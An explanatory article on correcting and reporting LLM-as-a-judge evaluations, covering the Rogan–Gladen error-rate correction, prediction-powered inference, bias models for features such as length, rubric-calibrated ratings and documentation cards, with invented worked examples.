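Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. The following invented example uses two wordings of the same criterion:

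| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when people prefer the first system (q1) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Agreement when people prefer the second system (q0) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Share reported for the first system (p) | 62% | 52% |
| Correction | 0.32 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.60 |
| Corrected share (θ) | 53.3% | 53.3% |

People prefer the first system on 533 of 1,000 pairs. With the first wording, the judge picks that system on 480 of these pairs and mistakenly on 140 of the other 467, for a total of 620. With the second wording, it picks that system on 427 of the 533 and mistakenly on 93 of the 467, for a total of 520. The 10-point gap comes entirely from how often the judge's mistakes favor each system, even though it looks like a real effect of the criterion.

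The second wording gives a result closer to the true share here only because that share is near 50%. Equal error rates move every result toward 50%. If people preferred the first system 90% of the time, the second wording would give 74% and the first wording would give 84%.

The two wordings are equally good at distinguishing cases where people prefer the first system from those where they prefer the second. The usual measure of this, Youden's J, is q0 + q1 − 1, which equals 0.60 for both. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of q0 and q1, which ranks them in the same order as J. A judge that always chooses the same system has a J of zero, however often people agree with it, and no correction is possible.

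The formula corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. With the first wording, the judge is wrong on 193 of the 1,000 pairs, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones. The error rates show only how far to trust each kind of verdict. People agree with the judge 77% of the time when it chooses the first system (480 of 620) and 86% of the time when it chooses the second (327 of 380).

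### When labels alone do better

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge's error rates are the same on labeled and unlabeled pairs. The second assumption fails if, for example, the labeled pairs are mostly clear-cut and the unlabeled ones are close. The error rates also have to be estimated separately for each wording, but this takes no new human labels because the judge can compare the same labeled pairs again with the new wording.

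Error rates estimated from a limited number of labels add uncertainty. If people label m1 pairs where they prefer the first system and m0 where they prefer the second, and the judge compares n other pairs, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

The denominator is J squared, so a weak judge greatly increases the uncertainty. The next table shows the results of this formula and two related ones for the first wording, using 200 randomly chosen labeled pairs and 1,000 unlabeled ones.

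| Method | Expected result | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's share, uncorrected | 62% | ±3 points |
| Judge's share, corrected for error rates | 53.3% | ±10 points |
| Human labels alone | 53.3% | ±7 points |
| Human labels, adjusted with the judge's verdicts | 53.3% | ±6 points |

The uncorrected result looks the most precise, but its range doesn't include the true share. The corrected result is right on average but less precise than an estimate from the 200 labels alone. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help much, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 9 points.

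Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same number of labels alone, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, and just above that level the correction wins only when the true share is near 50%. When both are 0.90, it wins when the true share is between about 17% and 83%.

They then tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot responses. None of the seven met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of responses with human preferences, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Better judges may not be enough on tasks where people disagree. If two voters agree on two-thirds of pairs, no judge could match individual votes more than 79% of the time.

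The last row of the table uses a different method, called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which pairs people labeled:

estimate = human share on labeled pairs + λ × (judge's share on unlabeled pairs − judge's share on labeled pairs).

Suppose people prefer the first system on 52% of the labeled pairs, and the judge chooses it on 60% of those pairs and 62% of the unlabeled ones. The labeled pairs seem slightly unfavorable to the first system, so the estimate should rise above 52%. The best λ in this example is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 52 + 0.53 × 2, or about 53%.

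When the judge is useless, the best λ is zero, so the estimate uses only the human labels. Choosing λ well therefore avoids the main weakness of the error-rate correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered estimates have lower variance than estimates from the error-rate correction when the labeled pairs are a random sample of the whole collection.

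The error-rate correction has an advantage when people prefer the first option more or less often in the labeled set than in the main collection. When Lee and colleagues simulated such labeled sets, this correction stayed accurate while the other methods became biased. But it works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the labeled set and the main collection.

### Error rates borrowed from another system

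Correcting a judge's verdicts on several AI systems with one set of error rates takes fewer human labels, but Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it can make the results worse. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge whether answers to biology questions were correct. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts on both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

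The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), so a single set of error rates for both models was wrong for at least one of them. Dividing by a small J then magnified the error. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real difference.

These verdicts were about single answers, but Fiedler notes that win rates have the same kind of bias. Error rates from comparisons between systems A and B may not hold for A and C, especially if C writes in a different style. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

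### Ranking systems with a small human sample

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correction improves rankings. They used human votes to rank six older chatbots by win rate, then tried to recover that ranking from a judge's verdicts. They estimated the judge's error rates from human votes on a random 10% of the pairs, and repeated the test with 100 random splits.

| Judge | Pairs with human labels | Correct ranking, uncorrected | Correct ranking, corrected |
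|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the first two judges but hurt GPT-4.1, whose uncorrected ranking was usually right already. A judge's errors can distort every win rate and still leave the order intact, in which case correcting them mainly adds noise. With more labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too. (Its uncorrected ranking was right less often in that test, probably because fewer pairs were left for it to judge.)

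The six chatbots' true win rates ranged from 21% to 85%, and the two closest were 6 points apart. Telling apart candidates of more similar quality would take many more labels.

### Modeling the gap pair by pair

A more detailed model can adjust the judge's probability on each pair. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that judges and people respond to the same underlying preference but that judges also react differently to features such as length. If Z_h is the strength of the human preference for text B and Z_l the judge's, then

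Z_l = β Z_h + γ X,

where X is B's lead on some feature, γ is the judge's extra reaction to that feature, and β is how strongly the judge responds to the shared preference. Rearranging gives Z_h = (Z_l − γX) / β. The researchers calculate Z_l from the judge's probabilities and use human labels to estimate β and γ.

Suppose a judge gives B a probability of 0.77, which corresponds to Z_l = 1.2, and β is 2. Without any features, Z_h is 0.6 and the predicted chance that a person prefers B is 0.65. If B is also longer by one unit and γ is −0.5, the judge undervalues length compared with people. Z_h is then (1.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.85, and the predicted chance is 0.70. (The full model also allows ties.)

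Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on scores for single responses and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, the model's predictions were better than the judges' own probabilities. On the comparisons, though, a standard logistic regression did about as well.

Adding features showed where judges and people differ. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave less credit than people did to long responses and to creative, engaging ones, and more credit to bold text. This is compatible with the common finding that judges favor length, because a judge can favor long responses and still favor them less than people do. Telling such a judge to penalize length would make it agree with people even less.

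The feature estimates describe associations, not causes, and they depend on which features the model includes. If long responses also tend to be more thorough and the model has no measure of thoroughness, the estimate for length will include some of the effect of thoroughness.

### Putting separate comparisons on one scale

Bradley–Terry ratings are only relative, so ratings from different sets of texts can't be compared. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for search results by combining comparisons with an absolute rubric.

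The judge first compares the documents found for each search query, which gives every document a rating within that query. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The easiest is whether the document is on the right topic, and the hardest is whether it covers the topic in depth. The criteria are the same for every query, so they can link the separate scales:

P(document passes criterion c) = sigmoid(γ_c(τ_j × rating + α_j − β_c)).

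Here β_c is the difficulty of the criterion and γ_c is how sharply it separates documents. For each query j, α_j shifts the ratings and τ_j stretches them. Suppose two documents from different queries both have a rating of 1, and τ is 1 for both queries, but α is −2 for the first and 1 for the second. Their calibrated scores are then −1 and 2. With the paper's values for the criterion "directly answers the question" (β = 0.71, γ = 1.16), their chances of passing are 12% and 82%.

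To check the calibrated scores, 46 people graded documents without seeing the judge's results. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after. The calibration used only the judge's answers, so the human grades tested it independently.

Calibration shifts and stretches all the ratings for a query together, so it never changes the order of that query's documents and can't correct a wrong choice between two of them. It can show that the winner of a comparison for one query is worse than the loser of a comparison for another.

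The choice of rubric seems to matter little for comparing search systems. Schmidt and colleagues tried 16 versions, and a clear difference between two systems reversed only when the rubric ignored the query or when all its criteria were about equally easy or hard. Judging essays or stories would require different criteria, and their wording might matter more.

### What to record about a criterion

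A reported agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings the researchers tried. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose 45 questions, grouped into five cards, for documenting a language model judge. One card covers what the criterion is meant to measure, where it came from, how the researchers validated it, what it misses and whose values it reflects. Another covers the trial phase, including the prompts tested, any changes to the criterion and the reason for stopping.

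A completed card also includes the final prompt, the model version and the date of use. The cards recommend defining the quality of interest before choosing how to measure it, so that the judge's abilities don't determine what is evaluated. The paper doesn't test whether filling in the cards improves evaluations.

A short record based on these questions might look like this for an invented project that selects science passages:

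| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose passages for adults new to the subject |
| Criterion | "Which text would teach a beginner more?", with the full prompt attached |
| Source of the criterion | Written by the project team and checked by two teachers |
| What it misses | Factual accuracy and enjoyment |
| Human raters | Eight science teachers, but no beginners |
| Wordings tried | Six, with the results for each |
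| Changes | Replaced "reader" with "beginner" after the first trial |
| Stopping rule | Stop when agreement reaches 80% |
| Labeled pairs | 400 to choose the wording and 200 to test it, with no shared texts |
| Judge | Model version, date, settings and both orders averaged |
| Result on the test pairs | 81% agreement, with a margin of 5 points |

A team that reports a win rate should also report q1, q0 and whether it corrected the win rate. If the provider replaces the model, the team can keep the criterion and the human labels, but it has to run the new model on the labeled pairs before relying on its verdicts.
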